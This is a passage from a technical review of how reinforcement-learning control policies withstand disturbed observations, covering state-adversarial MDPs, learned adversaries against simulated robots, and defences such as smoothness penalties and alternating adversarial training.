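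On the two harder tasks, resetting the networks to random weights every 200,000 steps, while keeping the recorded experience, improved the final return. Averaged over tasks, the advantage of resetting grew with observation noise but not with action noise. But at the highest observation noise on the humanoid task, all the methods did about equally badly, and in the hardest settings the main failure was value estimates that grew out of control.

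Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that loss of plasticity also depends strongly on how widely a policy varies its actions during training. Both studies concern whether a policy can learn, which is a separate question from whether a finished policy withstands disturbances. The two questions become connected when engineers keep training the same network in service to follow changes in the plant.

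### Size and performance under disturbance

There is little direct evidence on how a policy's size affects its worst-case performance in control. None of the experiments described here holds the training data fixed, varies the size of the policy and reports its worst return or competitive ratio over a stated set of disturbances. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) varies both the network and physical parameters such as gravity and the mass of a pole, but only on two small tasks and to compare algorithms. Outside control, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) compares language models that use software tools. Larger models were more accurate in normal conditions, but under some disturbances they lost as much performance as smaller ones, or more. When the tools' behaviour changed, a model with 32 billion parameters lost 37.7% of its performance, compared with 29.3% for an 8-billion version.

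Most of the control experiments that include disturbances make networks smaller. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, studied pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. They prove that the return a policy loses to an adversary who alters its observations by up to ε is at most

a constant × L̃ × ε,

where L̃ is an upper estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, calculated from the sizes of its weights. Removing a weight can only lower L̃, so pruning can only tighten the bound.

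The title is stronger than the theorem justifies, because the actual loss can rise while its upper bound falls. Suppose two ReLU units each pass on a positive input y, and the network outputs 5y − 4y = y. Removing the weight of −4 lowers the Lipschitz bound L̃ from 9.1 to 7.1 but raises the true Lipschitz constant from 1 to 5. A policy that loses little under attack may also still control the system badly. For example, a policy with every weight removed is useless for control, even though an attacker cannot mislead it because it ignores its observations.

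The experiments are more informative. Pedley and colleagues pruned policies for three simulated robots during training and tested them against four kinds of disturbed observations, one random and three chosen to harm performance. The table compares policies pruned by removing the smallest weights with an unpruned policy that was also trained to resist disturbed observations.

| Robot | Weights removed | Return without disturbance | Average return under disturbance |
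|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Half-cheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Walker | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |

For the hopper and half-cheetah, pruning helps almost only under disturbance. The pruned walker performs better overall but loses a larger share of its return to disturbances than the unpruned one. The researchers chose the amount of pruning that gave the best scores in these same tests, which inflates the results. The gains were also unreliable. Across three robots and four pruning methods, the worst of the five training runs scored at or below the unpruned baseline in 9 of 12 cases, and in one case scored only 22% of the baseline.

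Quantisation also shrinks a policy, by storing each number with fewer bits. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, trained policies with quantisation applied and looked for small versions whose return stayed within the normal variation of 32-bit policies with 256 units per layer. The last column gives the time per decision on a cheap programmable chip.

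| Simulated robot | Units per layer | Bits per weight | Bits per input | Response time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 16 | 2 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Ant | 64 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3 | 4 | 15.4 |
| Walker | 128 | 2 | 3 | 162.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 256 | 3 | 8 | 243.2 |

The capacity a task needs evidently depends little on how complicated the robot looks. When Kresse and Lampert added random noise to the trained policies' observations, the small policies did at least as well as the 32-bit ones. They suggest that rounding filters out small errors, and that training forces the policy to tolerate jumps between neighbouring levels. This robustness may not hold against an adversary. When a reading lies at the edge between two levels, a tiny error can move it by a whole level, and random noise rarely produces the most harmful combination of such moves.

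A small policy can withstand large physical disturbances if its training covers enough variety. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained one network with 2,084 parameters to imitate all of them. The network's memory lets it adapt to the aircraft it is flying. It flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and stayed in control in gusts of up to 10 metres per second, with mismatched propellers, and after a blow that tilted one aircraft by more than 90 degrees. On one quadrotor model, its average tracking error was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 for a policy trained for that model alone. The flights do not show whether a larger network would have done better, because the researchers compared sizes only in simulation and only by how long the aircraft stayed within its flight limits.

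### Limits set by hardware

A policy has to produce each action before the plant has moved too far for that action to be useful. Kresse and Lampert give typical limits of 100 milliseconds for driving, a few milliseconds for the fastest control loops in robot arms and quadrotors, and 100 microseconds for controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor. Sensing and actuation use part of that time. On their chip, the walker and half-cheetah policies would already be too slow for the fusion limit, and 8-bit versions of the policies did not fit.

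The delay from a larger network can outweigh its extra accuracy. If a plant's deviation doubles every 50 milliseconds without correction, it grows by 7% during a small network's 5-millisecond calculation and by 100% during a larger network's 50-millisecond calculation. Faster processors shorten the delay but use more power. A high-end graphics processor can draw 700 watts, while a very small drone has a few watts in total. Large networks are also harder to verify, which matters if the policy must be proven safe.

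At 32 bits per parameter, the quadrotor policy occupies about 8 kilobytes and the largest humanoid policy about 168 megabytes. Eschmann and colleagues report that their quadrotor policy uses less than 10% of the processor on even the most limited of their aircraft. An earlier adaptive policy, with 114,872 parameters, would not run on any of the ten aircraft without an additional computer. The smaller network was still vulnerable to delays elsewhere in the control loop. Some of the aircraft bobbed up and down, and the researchers reproduced the motion in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds.

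## How much damage can small changes to a policy's inputs do?

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a perfect policy fail completely if an optimisation procedure chooses them. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to play the video game Pong from screen images, and it won every point. When an adversary could raise or lower each pixel's brightness in those images by up to 1/255 of the full range, without altering the game itself, the policy lost every point.

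### A model of disturbed observations

Zhang and colleagues describe this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds one element to an ordinary MDP: for each state s, a set B(s) of states that the adversary may report in its place. The adversary picks a report ŝ from B(s), the policy chooses its action from ŝ, and the plant responds to that action from the true state s. In the experiments, B(s) usually contains every ŝ whose readings each differ from the true ones by at most a budget ε. (A change in the plant, such as a heavier load, is a different problem, because the readings are then correct and the dynamics are not.)

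For a fixed policy π, the value of each state under the worst adversary satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the policy takes action a on receiving ŝ, p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the plant moves from s to s′ after action a, and R is the reward. The reported state ŝ affects only the choice of action, while the plant's response depends on the true state s. To solve the equation, one can start from any guess for V and repeatedly use the right-hand side to update the value of every state. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Because the minimum includes V(s′), the worst adversary may allow a good action now to bring the plant to a state where the adversary can do more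 harm later.

Finding this adversary means solving an MDP, because the policy is fixed and can be treated as part of the plant. The adversary's action is the state ŝ that it reports to the policy, the next state is s′ with probability Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a), and the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. By standard results for MDPs, a best adversary exists and needs neither randomness nor memory. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train an approximate one.

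The reverse problem, finding the best policy against a fixed adversary, is harder because the same report may come from several true states. The best policy therefore generally has to remember earlier reports and actions.

### A failure without a neural network

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without a neural network. An agent moving around a grid gains 1 for reaching a target, which ends the game, and loses 1 each time it enters a trap. Its policy is a table with one action for each cell, computed without approximation error. With correct observations, the agent reaches the target.

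The adversary may shift each report by one cell up, down, left or right. Under the best adversary, the agent enters a trap again and again and never reaches the target. (Zhang and colleagues give its reward as minus infinity. This must be the undiscounted total, because with their discount factor of 0.9 the agent cannot lose more than 10.)

Suppose a trap lies just north of the agent, so the table's action for the agent's cell is "east". One cell further east, the way north is clear, and the action is "north". If the adversary reports that the agent is in the eastern cell, the agent goes north into the trap. Both table entries are right, but the policy fails because neighbouring cells need different actions and the reported position may be one cell off.

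Zhang and colleagues call this an intrinsic weakness of the policy, as opposed to a weakness of the network that represents it. The Pong failure looks like a network weakness, because a change of one brightness level does not hide the ball. The right action is the same for both images, and a better network would output it. A smoother network would help in Pong. In the grid world, it could help only by giving both cells the same action, which would be wrong in one of them.

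Memory helps in the grid world. A standard solver computed a controller with eight internal states that chooses its actions from the history of reports. This controller earned close to the full reward against the same adversary. But the solver used that adversary's fixed rule to compute the controller, so a new adversary trained against the controller might do more damage.

### Why random actions can be better, and why no policy may be best

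Every ordinary MDP has a deterministic, memoryless policy that does at least as well as any other from every starting state. Such a policy always takes the same action on the same current observation. The 2020 paper uses a three-state example to show that an SA-MDP may have no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state, even if policies can choose actions at random.

In each state, the policy can stay or move to the next state in the cycle 1, 2, 3, 1. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step is worth 100. The adversary may report any of the three states to the policy. The table gives the value of four policies under the worst adversary.

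| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy has a value of 100 from every state when the reports are correct. But in state 1, the adversary can report state 2, so the policy stays and earns nothing. The Bellman equation for state 1 is V(1) = min(1 + 0.99V(2), 0.99V(1)), and its solution is zero. Every other deterministic policy whose action depends on the report also earns nothing.

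A policy that chooses its action by coin toss doesn't use the reported state, so the adversary cannot influence it, and it earns a reward half the time. No deterministic policy does at least as well from all three states.

No memoryless policy is best from every state. Always staying beats the coin toss from states 2 and 3, where it is worth 100. To match that value, a policy must stay in those states whatever the adversary reports. It must therefore stay whenever state 1 is reported, so it earns nothing from state 1 itself, where the coin toss is worth 50. A designer who knows how often the plant starts in each state can still compare the policies' average values. If all three states are equally likely, always staying averages 66.7 and the coin toss 50.

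*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that permitted disturbances rarely change which action is best in complex tasks. It proves that if none do, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under the worst adversary. Trained policies can still fail in that case because they only approximate the optimal one. Ordinary training makes the average error in the value estimates small, but robustness requires the largest error to be small.

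The theory covers a finite set of actions, and its condition is hard to meet when actions vary continuously. In the data-centre example, the best cut in power use changes with every change in the shortage, so the condition would hold only if the meter had no error. For such a plant, the useful question is how much a slightly wrong action worsens performance.

### Tests on simulated robots

Theory puts only a loose limit on that cost. Let D be the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the policy's action probabilities with and without the worst disturbance. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the loss of return is at most

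2R_max/(1 − γ)² × D,

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. (This corrects a constant in a bound from the 2020 paper; at γ = 0.99 the correction is about 1%.) With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the limit is 20,000 × D. But the return can never fall by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.01.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train adversaries against ordinary policies for four simulated robots. For each policy, they trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different training settings and kept the most damaging. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on their own policies with the same budgets. They also added a newer type of adversary, in which one part chooses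 the direction in which to push the policy's action and the other calculates a disturbance that pushes it that way. The table gives average returns.

| Robot | Budget ε | Year of test | No disturbance | Random noise | Most damaging adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2021 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| | | 2025 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 2021 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
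| | | 2025 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.15 | 2021 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
| | | 2025 | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 2021 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| | | 2025 | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 |

Random noise within the limit on each reading reduced the four-legged ant's return by 1% to 7%. The adversaries, under the same limit, made the return negative. In 2021, the strongest earlier method stopped the ant, leaving it with a return of 268, while the learned adversary made it run backwards.

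An adversary can change a policy's action more than random noise can, partly because it can coordinate the errors across readings. Suppose an action is a weighted sum of n readings, with weights of equal size. An adversary can choose the sign of each error so that they all push the action the same way, and their combined effect grows in proportion to n. Independent random errors mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. If the adversary's errors have size ε and the random errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the adversary's effect is √(3n) times the typical random one. That is about 18 times for the ant's 111 readings and about 111 times for a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels. The ratio is less than 6 for the hopper, which has only 11 readings, but a single fall ends its episode and all further reward.

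No single type of adversary was always the strongest. The two-part type lowered the 2025 ant policy's return to −3,107, compared with −1,398 for the older type, but on the hopper the older type did more damage, leaving a return of 79 compared with 823. A test can therefore show that a policy is fragile but cannot prove that it is robust, because an untried adversary might do more damage.

In 2026, Andam and colleagues attacked each policy with 2,328 adversaries, compared with between 30 and 216 in the earlier work they cite. This took about 1,382 processor-hours per policy. All the policies had been trained against disturbed inputs in some way, and the researchers reported the most robust policy from each method. Even so, the score of a walker policy trained with the 2020 method fell from 6,129 to 401. In the 2021 tests, the score of a walker trained with the same method fell from 4,487 to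 2,908. The two policies came from different training runs, so the harder test may not account for the whole difference.

### Policies with a learned world model

Some newer policies use a learned world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short internal state, updates that state with each new image, and predicts how it will change. The policy can then train on predicted sequences of events. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four such agents, all variants of a design called Dreamer, on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and ten balancing, reaching and walking tasks. Without disturbance, the agents succeeded on at least 97% of the robot-arm trials and scored 859 to 943 out of 1,000 on the other tasks.

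The adversary had full access to the networks and altered the images. The researchers averaged each agent's performance over a range of disturbance budgets, starting from zero, and expressed it as a fraction of the maximum score. The most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.87 on the robot-arm tasks under random noise and between 0.47 and 0.65 under five kinds of optimised disturbance. On the other tasks, it scored 0.82 under random noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under optimised disturbance. Dreamer-Pro, the least robust, scored only about 0.6 even under random noise.

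Of the five kinds of disturbance, two targeted the policy's output, by changing its choice of action or making that choice more random. One lowered the value estimate, which is the network's estimate of how well things were going, and the other two disrupted the internal state or its agreement with the model's predictions. Across 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the value estimate did the most damage in 32 cases and making the policy more random did the most in 28. Dreamer-type agents do not use the value estimate when they choose an action, so lowering it presumably does damage through the internal state, which the value estimate and the policy share. A test that targets only the policy's output could miss this damage.

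Zhang, Tan and colleagues also varied the timing on four of the tasks, with budgets up to 0.12. The table shows R2-Dreamer's scores under disturbances that lower the value estimate and, for comparison, under random noise.

| Images disturbed | Score |
|---|---|
| All, with random noise | 0.91 |
| All | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.68 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.74 |
| Every second image | 0.68 |
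| Every fourth image | 0.89 |
| Every sixth image | 0.94 |

Early disturbances did more damage than late ones, although they affected the same number of images. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist in the agent's internal state. That is plausible, but an early disturbance also leaves the robot in a bad position, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Clearing the agent's memory when the disturbance stops would separate them.

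Memory helped in the grid world because the solver computed a controller that accounted for the adversary. Memory alone does not protect a policy. In the 2021 tests, the score of an ant policy with memory and ordinary training fell from 5,696 to −513, almost as far as the score of the policy without memory.

### How realistic are these tests?

The adversary in most of these experiments can read the true state and alter every sensor at every step. An intruder who controls one meter, or who can interfere only occasionally, has much less power. When the disturbance affected only every fourth image, R2-Dreamer's performance fell only slightly more than it did under random noise. Li, Lv and colleagues describe strong malicious attacks as comparatively rare in real applications.

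The damage an adversary can do also depends on its knowledge of the policy. The Pong and world-model adversaries used the networks' internal calculations. The learned adversaries of 2021 did not need these, but they had to run the policy many times while disturbing its inputs and recording its rewards. That is easy with a copy of the policy and a simulator, but difficult for an outsider with access only to the working plant.

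Keeping a policy secret may not be enough to protect it, because disturbances designed for one policy can also mislead another. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues altered images to mislead one Dreamer variant on a reaching task, the other variants scored about 0.24 on average. When they altered images to mislead a second variant, the others averaged about 0.45. These agents share most of their design, so disturbances could transfer less well between unrelated policies. But *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, cites work by Fan and colleagues in which disturbances also transferred between different learning algorithms.

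For most plants, ordinary sensor error is a more common concern than an intruder, and neither the random-noise column nor the adversary column describes it well. If the errors in the ant's 111 readings were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all of them had the most harmful sign at a given step would be about 1 in 2.6 × 10³³. But real errors are often not independent. The error in a late reading depends on how fast the plant is moving, which is how delayed velocity readings made some of the quadrotors described earlier bob up and down. Tests with random noise therefore underestimate the harm that some ordinary faults can do.

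The budgets are hard to relate to real sensors. Andam and colleagues took theirs from earlier papers to make the results comparable, not from measurements of sensor error. For the simulated robots, the budget applies to normalised readings, which have usually been divided by their standard deviation. If a thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 °C and the temperature normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 °C, the normalised error is up to 0.05, a third of the ant's budget. If good control keeps the standard deviation down to 1 °C, the error is up to 0.5, more than three times the ant's budget. For images, the budget of 0.12 in the timing tests is about 31 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, whereas a change of one level defeated the Pong policy.

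An attack budget can also be so large that a test reveals nothing about the policy. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the effects of disturbances compound over an episode, and that overly strong ones can make a task impossible. In the three-state example, the adversary may report any state at any time, so its reports carry no information that a policy could use. In the grid world, the controller with memory did well against the adversary, which showed that a good result was still possible. The robot tests compare a policy's return under attack only with its own undisturbed return or with another policy's, so they do not show how much of the loss a better policy could have avoided.

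## Can training against disturbed inputs make a policy robust?

Training can greatly raise a policy's return under disturbance, but simply disturbing its inputs during training often ruins the policy. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried this on three simulated robots. In half of the training steps, an adversary altered the inputs to lower the policy's estimate of how well it was doing. The humanoid trained this way earned a return of only 234 even without disturbance, compared with 5,271 after ordinary training, and the walker's return was negative. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* suggests that strong disturbances can cause this by making a task so hard that the policy never sees the rewards it needs to learn from.

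Two other approaches work better. One penalises the policy during training if a disturbed reading would change its action. The other trains an adversary alongside the policy, so that both start weak and improve together.

### From a bound to a penalty

The penalty comes from the earlier loose limit on how much disturbed readings can reduce return. D now stands for the largest total variation distance, over all states and permitted readings, between the policy's action probabilities given the true reading and those given the disturbed one. The total variation distance between two distributions is the chance that a draw from one differs from a draw from the other when the draws are paired to agree as often as possible.

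Suppose two copies of a plant start in the same state, one with true readings and one with disturbed readings. At each step the policy chooses different actions in the two copies with a probability of at most D, so the chance that they have parted by step t is at most tD. Until they part, they earn the same rewards. After that, their rewards differ by at most 2R_max a step, where R_max is again the largest reward in absolute size. The expected loss is therefore at most

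2R_max × D × (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = 2R_max × D/(1 − γ)².

As mentioned earlier, the version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020 has a slightly different constant:

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D.

At γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 in the action probabilities gives a bound of about 198 × R_max on the loss. The largest possible loss is 200 × R_max, so the bound guarantees almost nothing here.

The bound is loose because it assumes the largest possible loss at every step after the two copies first choose different actions, although most plants can recover from one odd action. With D = 0.01 at every step, the copies first differ after 100 steps on average. The bound is still useful because it shows that reducing D lowers the largest possible total loss.

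### The penalty in PPO

Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to several algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO collects a batch of episodes, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. For a simulated robot, the network outputs a mean action μ(s), and the policy adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ that does not depend on the state s.

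Total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so the first step replaces it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The two are related by D ≤ √(KL/2). For two normal distributions with the same σ, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. The second step replaces the maximum over all states with a sum over the states in the batch. For a single action variable, this gives

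penalty = ½ × Σ_s max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/σ²,

where B(s) is again the set of readings that the adversary may report in state s. If the worst permitted reading moves the mean action by 0.1 and σ is 0.5, that state adds 0.02 to the penalty.

The third step is to find the worst reading for each state. An optimiser would normally start at the true reading and follow the gradient of the penalty, but the gradient there is zero because the action has not yet changed. Adding random noise to the search moves it away from this point, though it may still miss the worst reading. Convex relaxation instead passes the whole set of permitted readings through the network and computes a range that is certain to contain every possible output. This range gives an upper bound on the penalty, and training limits the penalty by reducing that bound.

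Finally, PPO minimises its usual loss plus κ times the penalty. The weight κ balances ordinary return against smoothness, and the researchers chose it by trying six values between 0.003 and 1.

Training with the noisy search raised the lowest return under five kinds of adversary from 734 to 1,403 for the hopper (ε = 0.075), from 914 to 2,468 for the walker (ε = 0.05), and from 884 to 6,074 for the humanoid (ε = 0.075). The humanoid's undisturbed return also rose, from 5,271 to 6,624. For policies that choose from a list of actions, the penalty applies unless the preferred action keeps a small lead in estimated value under every permitted reading. A Pong policy trained with this version of the penalty won every point under the same disturbance budget that made the ordinary policy lose every point.

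A smoothness penalty does not help a policy choose a safer plan. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather and the wide one in fog. The penalty steadies the agent's steering, but it does not account for the consequences of a wrong step, so it does not encourage the agent to take the wide bridge in fog.

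### Training a policy and an adversary in turn

A policy can learn to take the wide bridge if it trains against an adversary that exploits the narrow one. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained the policy and the adversary in turn. They froze the adversary, let the policy act on disturbed readings, and updated the policy with PPO. Then they froze the policy, used PPO to improve the adversary against it, as in the attacks described earlier, and repeated the cycle.

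The policy had to learn from the disturbed readings throughout, because the results were worse when the researchers updated it using the true states. The method also needs about twice as much experience as ordinary training, because each side must collect fresh episodes against the latest version of the other.

### Why memory can help

A policy with memory can do better against a fixed adversary, as in the grid world, because earlier readings can rule out some of the true states that fit the latest reading. Suppose an object moves one unit to the right at every step, and each reading can be wrong by up to 1. A reading of 5 means the object is between 4 and 6. If the previous reading was 3.2, the object was then between 2.2 and 4.2, so it is now between 3.2 and 5.2. The two readings narrow the range to between 4 and 5.2.

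An adversary can prevent this by adding the same error every time. Successive readings then agree with each other, and the range stays two units wide. Memory can still help if the policy has learned from training what this adversary tends to do, but that knowledge may be wrong for another adversary. (If an adversary pushes on the plant and leaves the readings correct, the policy faces an ordinary MDP and does not need memory.)

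Zhang and colleagues gave some policies a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next. They trained each type of policy 21 times and reported the run with median robustness. The table gives the lowest average return under six types of adversary.

| Robot | Budget ε | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness penalty | Alternating training | Alternating, with memory | Alternating, with memory and penalty |
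|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.15 | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | 0.15 | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

Memory improved alternating training on all four robots, and the policies also remained robust to types of adversary they had not trained against. On the ant, however, alternating training did little without the smoothness penalty. The adversary has to learn a disturbance for each of the ant's 111 readings, so it probably remained too weak to make the policy much more robust. On the hopper, with the penalty alone, raising κ never brought the worst return up to that of the best alternating version, and at κ = 1 the undisturbed return fell to 1,436.

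### Training without a separate adversary

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra experience by using value estimates that the policy's training already produces. Their method builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which can reuse experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. SAC estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state. The method measures the harm of a false reading ŝ in state s by estimating the value in s of the action that the policy would choose on receiving ŝ. The most harmful reading is the one with the lowest such value, so the adversary needs no value estimates or episodes of its own.

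In one version of the method, the simulated adversary mixes random readings with the worst reading that a gradient search can find. In the other, a small network learns to choose the readings, giving more harmful ones a higher probability. The table gives the lowest average return under eight kinds of disturbance, with the same budgets as before. The last column shows alternating training with PPO, which took 10 million steps, or 20 million for the ant.

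| Robot | SAC steps (millions) | Ordinary SAC | SAC with smoothness penalty | Gradient-search version | Network version | Alternating PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.5 | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,212 | 2,986 | 1,806 |
| Walker | 1.5 | 337 | 5,180 | 3,442 | 4,981 | 2,359 |
| Half-cheetah | 1 | −51 | 2,026 | 4,647 | 3,584 | 3,504 |
| Ant | 3 | −1,953 | 68 | 1,487 | 2,757 | 2,408 |

The new method used about a twentieth to a seventh as much experience and usually gave a better worst result. But the underlying algorithm accounts for some of the gain. On the hopper, ordinary SAC with no defence beat alternating PPO by more than 1,000 points, and on the walker, SAC with the older smoothness penalty did best. The method can also make a policy too pessimistic. On the ant, training the network version failed when every reading was disturbed during data collection. Disturbing about half of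 the readings generally worked well.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, use ordinary PPO episodes to estimate the return a policy would get with disturbed inputs. For each recorded action, they use convex relaxation to find the range of probabilities with which the policy could choose that action if its inputs were disturbed. They take the lowest probability in the range if the action turned out better than average, and the highest if it turned out worse. They divide this by the probability with which the policy originally chose the action to get a weight for that step. The product of these weights along an episode is the episode's weight in the estimate. Training then raises the estimated return or reduces its gap from the undisturbed return.

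The product of the per-step weights can become extreme. If each step has a weight of 0.8, an episode of 10 steps counts for 11% of its original weight, and one of 100 steps counts for about two ten-billionths. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each episode, increase the disturbance budget gradually, and choose estimators that vary less but are slightly biased.

### Setting the penalty's weight automatically

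Another method from Andam and colleagues deals with the choice of κ by treating robustness as a constraint. The designer sets the largest acceptable loss, such as 20% of the undisturbed return. After each batch, the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the loss. It raises the penalty's weight if the bound exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

The chosen percentage is a tuning setting rather than a guaranteed limit, because the algorithm drops part of the bound and rescales the penalty to keep training stable. One hopper policy trained with a 20% limit lost 53% of its return under the most damaging adversary, and a walker policy trained with a 10% limit lost 33%. These figures are for undiscounted return, whereas the limit applies to discounted return. Stricter limits did not always help. In one half-cheetah test, tightening the limit from 20% to 10% cut the return under attack from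 4,680 to 888.

The same study derives bounds for two other defences, and the smoothness penalty appears in both bounds. This may explain why adding the penalty helps these defences, although the bounds are too loose to predict by how much. One of the defences trains an extra network to estimate the return under the worst adversary. Adding the penalty raised that defence's worst return on the half-cheetah from −89 to 4,397.

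The two 2026 studies used the same networks, 2 million training steps and 2,328 adversaries per policy. In each cell of the table, the first number is the return without disturbance and the second is the return under the most damaging adversary. The version marked "action quality" also accounts for how much worse the disturbed actions are likely to be.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Training time (hours) |
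|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty, fixed weight | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 2.2 |
| Alternating training, no memory | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 5,401 / 343 | 2.5 |
| Smoothness as a constraint | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2.5 |
| Smoothness and action quality as a constraint | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 | 5,903 / 3,728 | 3.0 |
| Importance sampling | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 4,781 / 4,111 | 1.7 |

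Ordinary PPO took 1.2 hours. Importance sampling took 0.9 hours when it used larger batches from five parallel simulations. The alternating method did badly here, but this version had neither the memory nor the smoothness penalty that made it strong in 2021.

### What the defence costs without an adversary

On some tasks, making a policy robust greatly reduces its return when there is no disturbance. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests on the half-cheetah, ordinary SAC scored 10,985 without disturbance and −51 under the worst adversary, while the gradient-search version scored 6,027 and 4,647. The ordinary policy therefore has the higher average return unless the worst adversary is present in more than about half of episodes. It also scored higher under random noise within the same limits, with 6,411 against 5,900. These comparisons count a failure only as a low score, so if a failure could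 wreck the machine, robust training would be worthwhile even if attacks were much rarer.

On the ant, the defence did not lower the undisturbed score. The network version scored 6,719, compared with 6,583 for ordinary SAC. Under random noise, it scored 6,552, while ordinary SAC scored 996. A designer concerned only with this kind of noise would have good reason to use the defence on the ant but not on the half-cheetah.

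### Does the result depend on the adversary used for testing?

An adversary's strength depends on its training settings, and the best settings differ from one defence to another. Andam and colleagues tested six defences against adversaries of one type with 432 different settings. The strongest 5% of settings for one defence overlapped little with those for another. A researcher who reuses the settings that defeated an older defence may therefore overestimate the robustness of a new one. Trying a few settings at random was not a reliable substitute for the full search. In a separate test on one defence, random searches of 7 to 56 settings never found a stronger adversary than the full search did.

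A policy's measured robustness also depends on the type of adversary used to test it. For the half-cheetah policy trained with Nakanishi and colleagues' gradient-search version, the most damaging adversary used the policy's own value estimates to choose its disturbances, and it reduced the return to 4,647. Testing only adversaries trained by reinforcement learning would have given a worst return of 5,216.

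How a study summarises its results can also change which method looks best. On the walker, importance sampling did better than the fixed smoothness penalty when Andam and colleagues averaged over the most damaging 2% of adversaries or fewer, but worse when they included more. Both 2026 studies also used the full set of adversaries to choose which trained policy to report for each method, so a new training run would probably produce a worse policy than the one in the table.

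### Larger and different disturbances

Policies trained against disturbances of one size often do badly against other sizes. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes training a half-cheetah policy further against disturbances of a fixed size in each run. Each resulting policy withstood disturbances of about the size it was trained on, but did poorly against much smaller or larger ones. Varying the size at random during training widened the range of disturbances the policy could withstand.

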